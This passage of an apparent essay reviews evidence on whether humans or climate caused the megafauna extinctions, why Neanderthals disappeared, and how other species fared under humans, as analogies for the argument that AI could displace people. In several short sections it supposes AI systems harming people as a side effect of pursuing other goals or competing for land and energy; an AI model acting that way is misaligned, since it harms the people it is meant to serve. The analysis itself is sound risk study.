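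The genomes of living animals also hold traces of past population sizes. An animal inherits two copies of its genome, and the pattern of differences between them depends on how many animals were breeding at various times. Svenning and colleagues describe a study by Bergman and others that used these differences to estimate the past populations of 139 surviving species of large mammal. More than 90% had declined sharply, with the largest species declining most, and none had increased significantly. The declines began between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, depending on the region. The earliest declines outside Africa are hard to attribute to humans, because most estimates put the main departure from Africa later. A population that split into isolated groups can also look like one that shrank in this kind of analysis.

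Mastodons, relatives of elephants, had tusks that grew throughout their lives and show when they matured. In the last thousand years before they died out, they matured at younger and younger ages. Hungry animals usually mature later, so this is evidence against starvation, one of the main ways a changing climate could have killed them.

### The case for climate

The archaeologists Donald Grayson and David Meltzer argued against hunting as the cause in *A requiem for North American overkill* (2003), which is still among the most cited papers in the debate. One argument for their position is that too much else changed at the same time. *Overkill, glacial history, and the extinction of North America's Ice Age megafauna* notes that other species died out along with the 38 genera of mostly large mammals, and that many survivors changed considerably, which suggests a broader cause than hunting.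 A species of spruce disappeared, which hunting cannot explain. Bison and bighorn sheep became smaller, and bison had lost much of their genetic diversity before people arrived.

Fossil dates are another problem for the overkill hypothesis. By one count, North America lost 37 genera, but only 16 of them have a last known fossil from between 13,800 and 11,400 years ago. The other 21 may also have survived until then, since the youngest known fossil of a species almost never comes from its last member. But showing that hunters killed off an animal requires evidence that it was still there when they arrived.

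Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, tried to track human and animal populations over time. They reasoned that if hunting was responsible, the animals should decline as people increase. They used radiocarbon dates to estimate population sizes roughly, because a larger population leaves more bones and hearths to date. In three cases the extinctions seemed linked to hunting, in five they fitted climate change, and in one both seemed to be involved.

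*Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021) analysed the same data differently. A radiocarbon date is a range of possible years. Broughton and Weitzel had added the ranges together, so a rise in their curve could mean more animals or less certainty about the dates. Stewart and colleagues instead generated many possible histories that fitted the dates, and tested each one for a link with human numbers and with temperature. They used 521 dated animals and 938 dates from human sites.

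The researchers found no link between human and animal numbers from 15,000 to 11,700 years ago, either for all the animals together or by type and region. They did find that animal numbers fell as the climate cooled, and this held when they extended the climate analysis to cover 20,000 to 10,000 years ago. Most of the animals seemed to become more common in the warm period before the Younger Dryas and to decline soon after the cold began, although horses declined earlier.

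Large animals had already survived the much colder peak of the ice age, so cold alone cannot have killed them. Stewart and colleagues argue that the Younger Dryas brought an unusual combination of changes. The seasons became more extreme, so plants had less time to grow. Carbon dioxide rose, which can make leaves less nutritious. In some regions the vegetation changed within a century. Moose and deer could cope with a shorter growing season and a narrower diet better than mammoths and sloths could.

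This is strong evidence against the simple account in which a growing human population hunted the animals to extinction, but weaker evidence against humans having any part in it. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that even a small number of hunters could have disrupted whole communities of animals by killing the most important plant-eaters. The period also contains only one great decline, so anything else that changed at about the same time will correlate with it. Stewart and colleagues' dated bones are also hard to reconcile with the dung fungus record, because the spores decline before the cold and the bones mostly after it. In 2022 Pelton and colleagues objected that no accurate measure of population exists for North America in those years. If the objection is right, it also counts against Broughton and Weitzel's results. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) published a reply.

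### Kill sites and mammoth meat

The *Clovis* people lived in North America about 13,000 years ago and made large stone spear points with a groove at the base. Archaeologists have found their points with the remains of mammoths or related animals at only 15 well-documented sites. Critics of the overkill hypothesis think this is far too few if hunting killed off these animals across the continent. They add that sites of the same age with butchered bison, elk, moose or deer, all of which survived, are several times as common.

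The number of kill sites we should expect depends on how many kills leave a trace. In the example of the herd, the hunters kill about 300,000 mammoths in 340 years. Archaeologists would have 15 sites if they found one in every 20,000 of those kills, and 300 if they found one in every 1,000. At the higher rate, having only 15 would be a serious problem for the hunting explanation, but nobody knows the true rate. University of Utah's *Pleistocene Megafaunal Extinctions in North America* describes a test by Wolfe and Broughton that doesn't require knowing it. They compared how often each species turns up at kill sites with how often its fossils turn up anywhere. Species with more fossils overall also turned up more often at kill sites, as they would if hunters took large animals whenever they met them. The extinct species were therefore not especially rare at kill sites, given how common their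 fossils are.

The bones of a Clovis child buried in Montana hold chemical traces of what the mother ate. Mammoth made up an estimated 40% of her diet, according to Archaeology's *Clovis Diet Relied Mostly on Mammoth*. One skeleton cannot establish what people ate across a continent, but in July 2026 some of the researchers behind that estimate published a much wider study in *Science Advances*. Ben Potter, James Chatters and their colleagues examined animal bones from 50 early sites between Alaska and South America. They multiplied the number of animals of each species by the amount of meat one animal would provide. By this measure, 83% to 88% of people's food came from megaherbivores, according to McMaster University's *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere, researchers find* (2026).

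Counting by meat favours big animals, since one mammoth with 3,000 kg of meat outweighs 2,000 rabbits with 1 kg each. Potter and colleagues checked for this by artificially raising the numbers of small animals, and megaherbivores still ranked far ahead. They also compared the bones with the expected numbers of each animal in the surrounding country. Mammoths should have been rare and rabbits common, but at the sites the reverse was true. This comparison is sound as long as rabbit bones survive and get noticed nearly as often as mammoth bones.

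Potter and colleagues also found that the extinctions followed people south. Mammoths and horses disappeared from Alaska about 13,300 years ago. The large animals that Clovis people hunted were gone by 12,800 years ago, and the last giant sloths of South America by about 11,600. *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points* also links the South American losses to a type of stone point and a growing human population. The Clovis-era losses came just after the Younger Dryas began, so their timing fits either hunting or climate as the cause, but the whole sequence is harder to explain by one cold spell. Potter thinks hunting was a major cause and that climate change added to its effect by shrinking the animals' habitat.

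Also in July 2026, Metin Eren, David Meltzer and three colleagues published a review of the 15 Clovis sites. Nearly all meat-eating animals scavenge when they can, and so have most human groups on record. Archaeologists can find the same bones, cut marks and broken points whether people speared a mammoth or scavenged one that died naturally. The researchers conclude that Clovis people probably both hunted and scavenged mammoths, and that archaeologists cannot tell which happened at any particular site, according to Popular Archaeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters*. Meltzer suggests that the chemical traces in the Montana child could have come from a mother who ate maggots.

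Scavenging could explain mammoth bones at a campsite, but it is a less likely explanation for a way of life built around mammoths from Alaska to South America, because mammoths were rare and finding a carcass was unpredictable. Eren and Meltzer's point still holds against any argument that treats all 15 sites as proven kills. The case that hunters caused the extinctions in North America has to rest mainly on timing and on comparisons with other places.

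### Australia's missing dates

Australia lost every land animal above 50 kg other than humans, but archaeologists have found no kill sites there. The extinctions happened near or beyond the limit of radiocarbon dating, about 50,000 years ago, so researchers have to use other methods. About a third of the extinct species have no dates.

Many researchers place Australia's megafauna extinctions between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, while people were spreading across the continent. Others think the record is too patchy to support any such window, as *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) explains. Some species were last recorded well before 50,000 years ago, and others seem to have survived in places for tens of thousands of years after people arrived. If people arrived 65,000 years ago, as some estimates suggest, they could not have wiped out the megafauna in a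 rapid "blitzkrieg" of hunting, but they could still have caused a slow decline.

Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues (2016) reached the conclusion stated in their paper's title, *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*. Our World in Data also cites a 2025 study by Arman and others, who found that extinct giant kangaroos ate a wide range of plants and so should have coped with a changing climate. They concluded that humans were probably the cause. This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on whether they considered all the plausible alternatives, but the finding rules out one of the simpler ways drought could have killed the kangaroos.

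### Losses before *Homo sapiens*

Africa and southern Asia lost fewer species than other places in the Late Quaternary. Martin thought this was because human ancestors had lived there for a very long time, so the animals had learned or evolved to avoid them. Some of the animals most vulnerable to hunting may also have died out much earlier.

There are signs that humans caused the megafauna extinctions. Africa's sabre-toothed cats were extinct by about a million years ago, if not earlier, and its megaherbivores had been growing less diverse since early in the same ice-age era. Giant tortoises, which are easy to catch and kill with a stone tool, disappeared first from Africa, then from mainland Eurasia, then in large numbers from Australia and the Americas, and last from islands. *Earliest evidence of elephant butchery at Olduvai Gorge (Tanzania)* reports that butchery of very large animals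 became more common there after 1.8 million years ago, long before our species existed.

Researchers have also linked these early losses to climate, and evidence of butchery does not show that hunting drove a species to extinction. The tortoises are the most persuasive case because their losses follow the spread of humans and their relatives across three separate stages. If earlier species of *Homo* caused some of the losses, then the rise of humans includes more than one newcomer, and a newcomer did not need language, farming or anything like modern technology to do lasting damage. Neanderthals also hunted large animals, but no extinctions on the scale of the later ones followed them.

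### How the researchers divide

*The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* analysed 360 papers published between 1959 and 2024. Of these, 23% attributed the extinctions mainly to humans, 23% mainly to climate, and 20% to a combination. About a third named no main cause. Among papers that named one, support for climate peaked at 44% in 2010–2014 and has since fallen to 28%, while mixed explanations have risen from 19% to 35%.

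Conclusions about the cause vary considerably by field. In ecology journals, 36% of papers attributed the extinctions to humans and 17% to climate. In journals of Quaternary science, which studies the ice ages and what came after, 15% attributed them to humans and 31% to climate. In archaeology, 58% of papers named no main cause.

Researchers' conclusions also depend on where they look. Studies of Eurasia and the Arctic mostly favour climate as the cause, while studies of the whole world overwhelmingly favour humans. This may be partly because a study of one region will nearly always find some change in climate near the time of an extinction. In a global study, researchers can compare places where the same change killed animals with places where it didn't, and human arrival is often the difference. But global studies rely on large collections of dates gathered by others, and some have contained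 errors that an archaeologist would have caught.

Svenning and colleagues conclude that the evidence strongly supports humans as the dominant cause, with little or no role for climate. According to the 2025 review, opinion on Australia and the Americas is still deeply divided despite that conclusion. Both statements can be true, because experts can stay divided after the evidence has begun to favour one answer. The 360 papers are also not independent opinions, because a fairly small number of research groups wrote many of them.

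Recent work outside those 360 papers allows for both causes. Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues simulated about 2,000 mammal species, including humans, in *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline* (2026). In their simulation, harsh conditions at the peak of the ice age weakened the large animals, and the spread of modern humans was then crucial in driving mammoths, mastodons and giant sloths to extinction. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (Raia, Castiglione and colleagues, 2026) also describes the human contribution as combining with climate.

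### What each answer means for the incumbents

If humans were the main cause, the extinctions are good evidence that a more capable newcomer can destroy incumbents without planning to, as the herd example illustrates. The humans had stone tools and numbered only a few million worldwide. But hunters wanted the mammoths themselves, for food, whereas in the argument about indifference, machines harm people as a side effect of pursuing another goal. An AI system would have no such use for people, so the comparison works only if its goals require something that people need, such as land or energy.

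If climate was the main cause, the second species argument would lose most of the extinct megafauna, its largest set of victims, along with Freitas-Groff's 50% figure. It would keep its central example, gorillas, because humans still decide what happens to them today.

If climate and humans both contributed to the extinctions, humans may have been a necessary cause or may have made hardly any difference. Suppose that worse pasture cuts a herd's natural growth from 4% a year to 2%, and that hunters take 3%. The herd could survive either one alone, but together they make it shrink by 1% a year, and it falls from 100,000 to 100 in just under 700 years. Both causes were necessary, so the animals would have survived if humans had stayed away, and the case supports the argument almost as well as pure overkill would. But if the herd was already dying out and the hunters only killed the last few,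 humans made hardly any difference. Papers that attribute the extinctions to both causes do not always separate these two possibilities, and which of them is right matters more here than how much of the blame climate deserves.

The dispute changes the estimates only modestly. Someone who thought it 70% likely that the extinctions would not have happened without humans could cut Freitas-Groff's 50% to 35%, and his 6.25% for the average great ape to about 4.4%. Averaging over all primates instead of great apes changes the estimate by a factor of 56.

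Climate can't easily explain the island extinctions, even if it caused every loss on the continents. Almost every study of island extinctions in the 2025 review blames humans at least in part. Researchers broadly agree that people played a central role on Madagascar and New Zealand, though they still debate how fast the extinctions happened, and some partly blame climate for those on Madagascar. The clearest case is New Zealand, where moa DNA shows no sign of decline until shortly before the birds vanished, within a few centuries of the main Polynesian settlement and thousands of years after the last ice age ended. Island species have nowhere to retreat to and often no experience of predators on the ground, so these losses are a poor guide to how often newcomers destroy incumbents in general. But they do show that people with simple technology could wipe out a whole group of large animals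 that had been doing well until humans arrived.

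## What happened to the other human species

At least four other kinds of human lived in Europe and Asia within roughly the last 100,000 years, and none survives as a separate population. If intelligence could protect an established species from *Homo sapiens*, these humans had a better chance than less intelligent animals such as mammoths. Neanderthals made sophisticated tools, decorated their bodies and survived hundreds of thousands of years of harsh northern climates.

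### The last traces

| Species or group | Known from | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Europe, western Asia, Siberia | About 40,000 years ago, perhaps later in southern Spain |
| Denisovans | Siberia, the Tibetan Plateau, other parts of Asia | A rib from Tibet, 48,000 to 32,000 years old |
| *Homo floresiensis* | Flores, Indonesia | Bones about 60,000 years old, stone tools about 50,000 |
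| *Homo luzonensis* | One cave on Luzon, Philippines | A few bones and teeth, at least 50,000 years old |

Two more species may belong on the list. The youngest known *Homo erectus* fossils, from Java, are about 110,000 years old, so that species had probably died out before the main departure from Africa. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa more than 230,000 years ago, when early *Homo sapiens* already existed, and nobody knows when it disappeared.

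Even the Neanderthal date is uncertain. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* describes small groups in southern Spain about 37,000 years ago and puts the effective end of the species at 34,000 years ago. But traces of modern carbon make an old bone look younger, and Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues suspect that this affected some of the youngest dates in their sample (*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, 2026). The two island species could have survived for tens of thousands of years after their youngest known fossils, but they may also have died out before *Homo sapiens* arrived.

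Freitas-Groff's rough guess was that we caused the extinction of one of about 18 species in the genus *Homo*. Most of those 18 disappeared too early to have met *Homo sapiens*. If we count only the four in the table, all four disappeared, but the cause is unproven in every case. Only the Neanderthals left enough evidence to test competing explanations.

### Replacement without an advantage

The usual explanation is that *Homo sapiens* was better at something, such as hunting, language or making tools. A small advantage could have grown. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* describes a feedback loop in which larger populations keep more of their inventions, and those inventions support even larger populations.

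Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, asked whether modern humans needed an advantage to replace Neanderthals. In their model, neither species is better at surviving or spreading. It starts with bands of modern humans in Africa and bands of Neanderthals in Europe and the Levant. At each step, a random band dies out and a copy of another band from the same region takes its place, whichever species that band belongs to. Occasionally, a band from Africa reaches Europe and may take the empty place instead.

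The Neanderthals always disappear eventually, because more modern humans can arrive from Africa if those in Europe die out, but nobody replaces the Neanderthals if they die out. Suppose Europe has room for 100 bands. A modern band that has just settled has the same chance as any other band, 1 in 100, that its descendants will eventually hold every territory. If 100 modern bands settle at widely separated times, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If 500 settle, it is over 99%.

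The model also fits the time the replacement took. Kolodny and Feldman assumed the two species overlapped for 12,000 years. For a European population of 5,000 in bands of 50, they could reject the model only if a territory changed hands less often than about once every 500 years.

This result depends mostly on one-way migration from Africa, which could conceal an advantage. Africa may have had more people to send because its people were better at getting food. Kolodny and Feldman also tried migration in both directions, with ten times as many bands in Africa and equal numbers of migrants each way, and the Neanderthals still won only about 10% of the time. The disappearance of the Neanderthals is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that they were less capable, though the result does not establish that the two species were equally capable.

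If modern humans had a strong advantage over other human species, they should have advanced fairly steadily. Cases where they gained ground and then lost it would point towards chance. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) describes one such case. A small population of modern humans, with perhaps 300 breeding members, lived in what are now Germany and Czechia about 45,000 years ago and left no detectable descendants. This is only modest evidence for chance, because a cold spell could have wiped out the population even if it had better tools.

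### Small populations and inbreeding

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues left *Homo sapiens* out of their models in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (2019). They simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 Neanderthals over 10,000 years, running each setting ten times, with software that conservation biologists use for endangered animals. They took birth rates from recent hunter-gatherers, and death rates from a standard table that closely matches those of hunter-gatherers, so as not to assume that Neanderthals were inferior.

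Inbreeding alone threatened only the populations that started with 50 members. *Allee effects* did more damage. These are the difficulties that animals have when there are few of them, such as finding a mate or getting help with hunting and childcare. The model includes only the effect on births:

*E* = *p*₀ × *N*/(*N* + *A*)

*E* is the share of women who give birth in a given year, *N* is the population, *A* is the strength of the Allee effect, and *p*₀ is the share who would give birth if population size were no obstacle. Vaesen and colleagues set *p*₀ at 33%, or one birth every three years. At a population of 1,000, all ten runs ended in extinction once *A* reached 301. That lowers *E* to about 25%, or one birth every four years, a normal interval among living hunter-gatherers.

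Nobody has measured *A* for Neanderthals, though, and a population with four-year intervals can last if enough of its children survive. Small changes in survival matter just as much. In the *Living on the edge* model, a fall of less than 1.5% in the survival of the youngest children leads to extinction within 2,000 years.

Timing is the harder problem for this explanation. Genetic studies suggest that there were already few Neanderthals about 400,000 years ago. If bad luck was equally likely to wipe them out at any time since then, the chance of it happening in the 10,000 years when modern humans were spreading through Europe is 1 in 40. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans settled between Neanderthal groups and cut them off from each other, which hastened an extinction that was likely anyway. If so, modern humans could have done great harm without fighting the Neanderthals or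 taking their food.

The newest DNA evidence makes a slow genetic decline less likely. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied 27 late Neanderthals from Belgium and France and found no close relatives among those they could compare. The best-preserved genome showed no sign of recent inbreeding, unlike older genomes from Siberia, and harmful mutations had not built up over time. Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, said this population "does not seem to be dying out" (Day, 2026, *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*). The groups were also well connected after modern humans had reached northwestern Europe, which counts against Vaesen and colleagues' idea of isolation, at least in that region.

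In Live Science's *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'*, Cosimo Posth, a geneticist who also worked on that study, gave more weight to low genetic diversity. He and others had found that late European Neanderthals descended from a single maternal lineage that spread after about 65,000 years ago. He thinks their low diversity left them less able to survive other shocks. Both findings can be right, since a population can have low diversity for a long time without its health getting worse.

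### Climate, disease and competition for land

Marco Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues tested whether climate could explain the Neanderthals' extinction by simulating Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago, using estimates of how much food each region offered. According to Discover Magazine's *Climate Change Alone Can't Fully Explain Neanderthal Extinction*, worsening conditions alone drove Neanderthals out of some regions but wiped them out completely in fewer than 2% of runs. The risk of extinction was much higher when *Homo sapiens* also expanded and occupied land that Neanderthals could otherwise have resettled after a bad period.

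Infobae's *La expansión del Homo sapiens determinó la desaparición del neandertal* (2026) reports that modern humans could live at densities about 25% higher than Neanderthals, and that widely separated Neanderthal groups were the most vulnerable. According to UNIAN's *Neanderthals Did Not Go Extinct Because of the Climate*, the researchers did not think modern humans needed superior intelligence or technology to replace Neanderthals. But something must explain the higher density, possibly a better way of getting food.

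The results of all such simulations depend on the assumed number of Neanderthals. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* gives estimates from 250 to 7,500 for Iberia alone, and the larger population would be much less likely to die out by chance.

Disease and violence are less convincing explanations for the whole disappearance. Neanderthal groups lived so far apart that an infection or a series of attacks would probably have destroyed some and missed others. *Living on the edge* also finds that a disease that cut infant survival by 10% everywhere would have wiped out the Neanderthals much faster than the archaeological record suggests.

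The evidence best supports the view that climate reduced the Neanderthal population and modern humans kept it from recovering. It is not known whether modern humans had any advantage beyond their numbers or, if they did, what it was.

### Absorption and survival in our genes

Some researchers think that the Neanderthals merged with *Homo sapiens* instead of dying out. The two certainly interbred. Stretches of Neanderthal DNA get shorter over the generations as chromosomes exchange pieces, so their length shows roughly how long ago the interbreeding happened. Sankararaman, Patterson and colleagues (2012), in *The Date of Interbreeding between Neandertals and Modern Humans*, used the DNA of living Europeans and could only estimate that it last happened 37,000 to 86,000 years ago. Sümer and colleagues had genomes from people who lived soon after the interbreeding, when the stretches were still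 long. They date it to between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago and conclude that all non-Africans studied so far have Neanderthal DNA from it. The interbreeding may have lasted many generations, since Iasi, Ringbauer and Peter (2021), in *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating*, found that DNA can be used to estimate its average date much better than its duration.

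People today whose ancestry is from outside Africa have 2% to 3% Neanderthal ancestry. Many people in New Guinea and Australia also have a few per cent Denisovan ancestry.

Interbreeding could have replaced the Neanderthals gradually. If newcomers supply a fraction *m* of a community's genes in each generation, the share of the original genes left after *t* generations is (1 − *m*)^*t*. At 1% per generation, less than 2% remains after 400 generations, or about 10,000 years. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* finds that repeated small immigrations could replace nearly all Neanderthal genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years.

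If that had happened, late Neanderthals should have had plenty of modern human DNA. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues report that none of the 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years with usable data had any recent modern human ancestry. By contrast, all 13 modern humans from Eurasia with genomes older than 40,000 years had Neanderthal ancestry. The children of mixed couples may have grown up mostly in modern human groups, which would mean that Neanderthals joined modern humans more than the reverse.

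The 2% to 3% of DNA inherited from Neanderthals could reflect either their near-total loss or a complete merger with a much larger modern human population. If there were 40 modern humans for every Neanderthal and everyone mixed freely, Neanderthals would have contributed about 2.4% of the genes. However, the Neanderthal DNA in living people is slightly more similar to that of a Neanderthal from Croatia than to that of Neanderthals from Belgium, so the Belgian groups probably contributed little, and some groups may have left no descendants.

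Whether this counts as survival depends on what was supposed to survive. About 6.7 billion people live outside Africa, and the 2% of their DNA that is Neanderthal adds up to as much as 134 million Neanderthals would have had, far more than the high estimate of 70,000 Neanderthals alive at one time. Measured by the spread of their genes, the Neanderthals did very well. But no community speaks a Neanderthal language or makes decisions as Neanderthals, so as a group they lost everything that disempowerment takes away and more. For an individual Neanderthal, having grandchildren in a modern human band was still much better than starving.

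AI could not absorb people in this way. AI systems might preserve human writing and ideas, but that would be little comfort to a person who wants their children to live.

### Whether Neanderthals are a better model than mammoths

A commenter on Freitas-Groff's paper preferred the other human species to mammoths as a model for our position, with good reason, since Neanderthals were rivals of modern humans and mammoths were prey. Kolodny and Feldman describe the two species' ecological niches (how they lived and what resources they used) as very similar, and the two may have replaced each other more than once at some sites. AI systems could likewise compete with people for work, energy and land. Neanderthals died out even though they had tools, cooperation and some kind of language, which is a reason to doubt that these would keep people safe.

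The overlap in needs is uncertain even for Neanderthals. Vaesen and colleagues call it a contested assumption and point out that living hunter-gatherers often avoid competing with their neighbours. The overlap is much weaker for AI, which does not eat or breed and could run in a desert where nobody wants to live. The main things both we and AI need are electricity, water, land and money. Losing work to a machine also differs from losing a hunting ground to another group, because what the machine produces can still feed the person it replaced if the owners share it or a government taxes it.

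Another difference is that Neanderthals may have numbered as few as 5,000, while there are now more than a million times as many people. In Kolodny and Feldman's model, the time to replacement grows with roughly the square of the population, so a population a million times as large would last about a trillion times as long. Allee effects are no danger to eight billion people either. But a large population is little protection against a newcomer that has a real advantage or can make thousands of copies of itself in a day.

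The Neanderthals' disappearance also supports the second species argument less than it seems to. If chance and migration were enough to replace them, their disappearance is no evidence that the more intelligent species wins. But it would also mean that newcomers could be dangerous without being more intelligent, and that a steady supply of them might be enough. The comparison with AI would become much closer if AI's use of land and energy grew until it limited how much food people could produce.

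## Which animals declined and which multiplied under humans

No other human species survived the spread of *Homo sapiens* as a separate population, but the fates of other animals varied. Mammoths disappeared, while the red junglefowl, a forest bird of southern Asia, gave rise to the chicken, now the most numerous bird on Earth. What this precedent suggests for humans facing AI therefore depends on which species we look at and what we count as doing well.

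### Six animals and what became of them

The last known aurochs, the wild ox of Europe, Asia and North Africa, died in a Polish forest in 1627. Its tame descendants, cattle, number about 1.5 billion and together weigh 420 million tonnes, slightly more than all the world's people, according to Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals*. The aurochs is among the most successful large animals that ever lived if success means the number of surviving copies of its genes, but farmers decide which bulls breed, when calves leave their mothers and when each animal dies.

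Wolves also left tame descendants, but in this case the wild form survives. There are a few hundred thousand wolves and perhaps a billion dogs. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) describes the dog estimate, which includes feral dogs, as plausible but on the high side. People fed dogs because they were useful or pleasant to have around, and shot wolves that took their sheep.

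Rats have multiplied although people dislike them. They eat stored grain and rubbish, and New York had about two million of them, or one for every four residents, according to one statistical estimate from 2014. A pair can raise dozens of young in a year, and poisoning most of a colony leaves more food for the survivors, so the colony often recovers.

Farmers keep more than 20 billion chickens at any one time. Most of those raised for meat live about six weeks. Poultry make up an estimated 71% of the weight of all birds, though the figure could be anywhere from 56% to 86% because nobody knows precisely how many wild birds there are.

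Mountain gorillas are the closest thing to a test of Bostrom's remark that the fate of gorillas depends on people. In the early 1980s about 250 lived in the Virunga mountains of central Africa, one of their two remaining homes. By 2016 there were more than 600, and the two populations together now number just over 1,000. Armed rangers, vets and money from tourists made this recovery possible. It depends on people as much as the earlier decline did, since the gorillas would be in danger again if the rangers left.

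Horses multiplied while people needed them to pull things. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors, lorries and cars had taken over their work. Numbers have risen since, mainly because people enjoy riding.

### The weight of the world's mammals

A head count treats a mouse and an elephant alike. To see how much of the living world each group makes up, biologists estimate its *biomass*, the combined weight of all its members. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, assembled a census of all life from hundreds of earlier studies. They weighed only the carbon in living things, which is about a sixth of an animal's live weight. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, then made a more careful estimate for mammals. They collected head counts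 for several hundred species and used these to build a model that estimated the rest. The two sets of results, in millions of tonnes of live weight, are close:

| | Bar-On and colleagues (converted from carbon) | Greenspoon and colleagues (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | about 18 | 20 (13–38) |
| Wild sea mammals | about 24 | 40 (20–80) |
| People | about 360 | 390 |
| Livestock | about 600 | 630 |

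Wild animals therefore account for about 5% of the weight of all mammals. Even if both wild figures were at the top of their ranges, the share would be only about a tenth. Dogs alone weigh about as much as all wild land mammals, and farmed pigs weigh about as much as all whales, seals and other marine mammals.

As recently as 1850, wild animals made up about half the weight of all mammals, according to a later study by Greenspoon's group, reported in Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025). Since then the total weight of wild mammals has fallen from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, while that of people and their animals has grown to about 1.1 billion, according to Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). Sea mammals fell from 130 million tonnes to 40 million, mainly because of industrial whaling. In 1850 African elephants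 alone weighed about as much as all 5,000 species of wild land mammal do now.

The older figures are much less certain than the recent ones, and the uncertainty grows the further back the comparison goes. The Weizmann totals leave about 70 million tonnes for wild land mammals in 1850, but Our World in Data takes 50 million from the same study. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that since before the megafauna extinctions, the weight of wild mammals has fallen about sixfold and the weight of all mammals has risen about fourfold, from 0.04 to 0.17 billion tonnes of carbon. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* objects that people quote this comparison without its uncertainty, although both Bar-On's group and the source of their early figure warned about it. Both trends would hold even if the early total were twice as high, but the weight of wild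 mammals would have fallen more than elevenfold and the total would only have doubled.

This was possible because people enlarged the food supply. They cleared forests, bred heavier crops and used fossil fuels to make fertiliser, so the land now feeds far more mammals than it did when all of them were wild. The total became several times larger, but nearly all the gain went to people and the animals they used. Wild mammals ended up with less in absolute terms, because the growth took place on their land. This is evidence against the argument, sometimes made by people hopeful about AI, that it will make so much more of everything that there will be plenty for everyone. It does not rule that outcome out.

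Mammals are also only a small part of animal life. Insects, crustaceans and their relatives make up about half of all animal biomass, and termites weigh roughly as much in total as people do. People mostly ignore termites. Nobody farms them, protects them or tries to wipe them out as a group, and they have fared better than many mammals.

Humans can ignore an animal only until they want something it has, including its habitat. Snails, mussels and limpets that never had anything to do with people live around hot springs on the sea floor, as much as 5,000 metres down. Biologists discovered many of these species barely ten years ago. ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500 las* (2026) reports that 125 of the 201 species assessed so far are at risk of extinction because companies want to mine the seabed.

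### Threatened and recovering species

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, which shows how close each assessed species is to extinction. The July 2026 edition covered 175,909 species. Of these, 951 (about 0.5%) were extinct, counting 83 that survive only outside the wild. Another 49,505 (28%) were threatened, and 91,517 (52%) were of "least concern". By December the list had grown to 180,090 species, of which 50,633 (still 28%) were threatened, according to Alsumaria's *هل يواجه كوكب الأرض انقراضا جماعيا جديدا؟*.

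The 0.5% figure understates the losses people have caused. Conservationists usually count from the year 1500, which leaves out mammoths, ground sloths and nearly everything else that disappeared in prehistory. *Circling the drain* counts just under 700 vertebrate species that went extinct, or extinct in the wild, in about 520 years, and adds that many small invertebrates must have been lost without being recorded.

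A species can also lose most of its members without dying out. *Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend* (Price, 2026) describes a report in which conservation organisations found that populations of thousands of vertebrate species fell by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022. This average counts small populations as much as large ones, so it does not mean that 73% of wild animals are gone. If one population falls from 100 to 10 and another from 10,000 to 9,000, the average decline is 50%, but the total number of animals has fallen by only 11%.

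Some populations have also made large recoveries, many of them in Europe. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s, Europe's beavers and bison have each increased by more than 16,000%, its wolves by more than 1,800%, and its red deer and wild boar by more than 300%. An increase of 16,000% is possible only where hardly any animals were left, so it reflects the earlier destruction as well as the recovery.

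The sei whale, one of the largest whales, has also increased, from about 15,000 adults in the mid-1970s to about 45,000 now. The population may still be 50% to 70% below its 1956 level, according to Down To Earth's *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*. The Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, was extinct in the wild in the 1970s, but descendants of captive animals were returned to the desert, and more than 1,200 adults now live there. In Australia, the numbat, a small marsupial, has increased from about 300 animals to between 2,000 and 3,000, but it occupies 0.04% of its former range.

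### What helped an animal, and whether people have it

Body size, which goes with slow breeding, was the best predictor of which animals declined in prehistory, and it still matters. About 47% of living mammal species weighing 10 kg or more are threatened, and another 12% are close to being threatened. Among bird species, most of which are much lighter, about 11% are threatened, according to Down To Earth's *SOE 2026*.

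But small animals that breed fast also suffer when people damage their habitat. The Straits Times' *Sei whales rebound, swine fever ravages Indonesian pigs* (2026) reports that 44% of freshwater clams, mussels and snails are at risk, mainly because of pollution and the water that farms take from rivers. Laying thousands of eggs doesn't help a species if its stream dries up. A widespread species is much safer from this kind of harm than one that lives in a single lake.

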